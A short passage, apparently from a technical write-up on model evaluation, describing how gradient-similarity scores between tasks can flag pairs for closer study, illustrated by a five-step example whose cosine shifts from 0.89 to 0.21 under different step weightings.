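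Evaluators could also use the scores to flag pairs of tasks for closer study. If two harmless tasks have similar gradients but very different success rates, researchers can look for a step that only one of them requires. If two tasks look unrelated internally but improve together after fine-tuning, they may share a skill that the measure did not detect. In the five-step example, the cosine was 0.89 with equal weight on every step and 0.21 with weights proportional to the model's errors. An evaluator who saw a gap that large would have reason to examine each step separately and would then find the fifth step.
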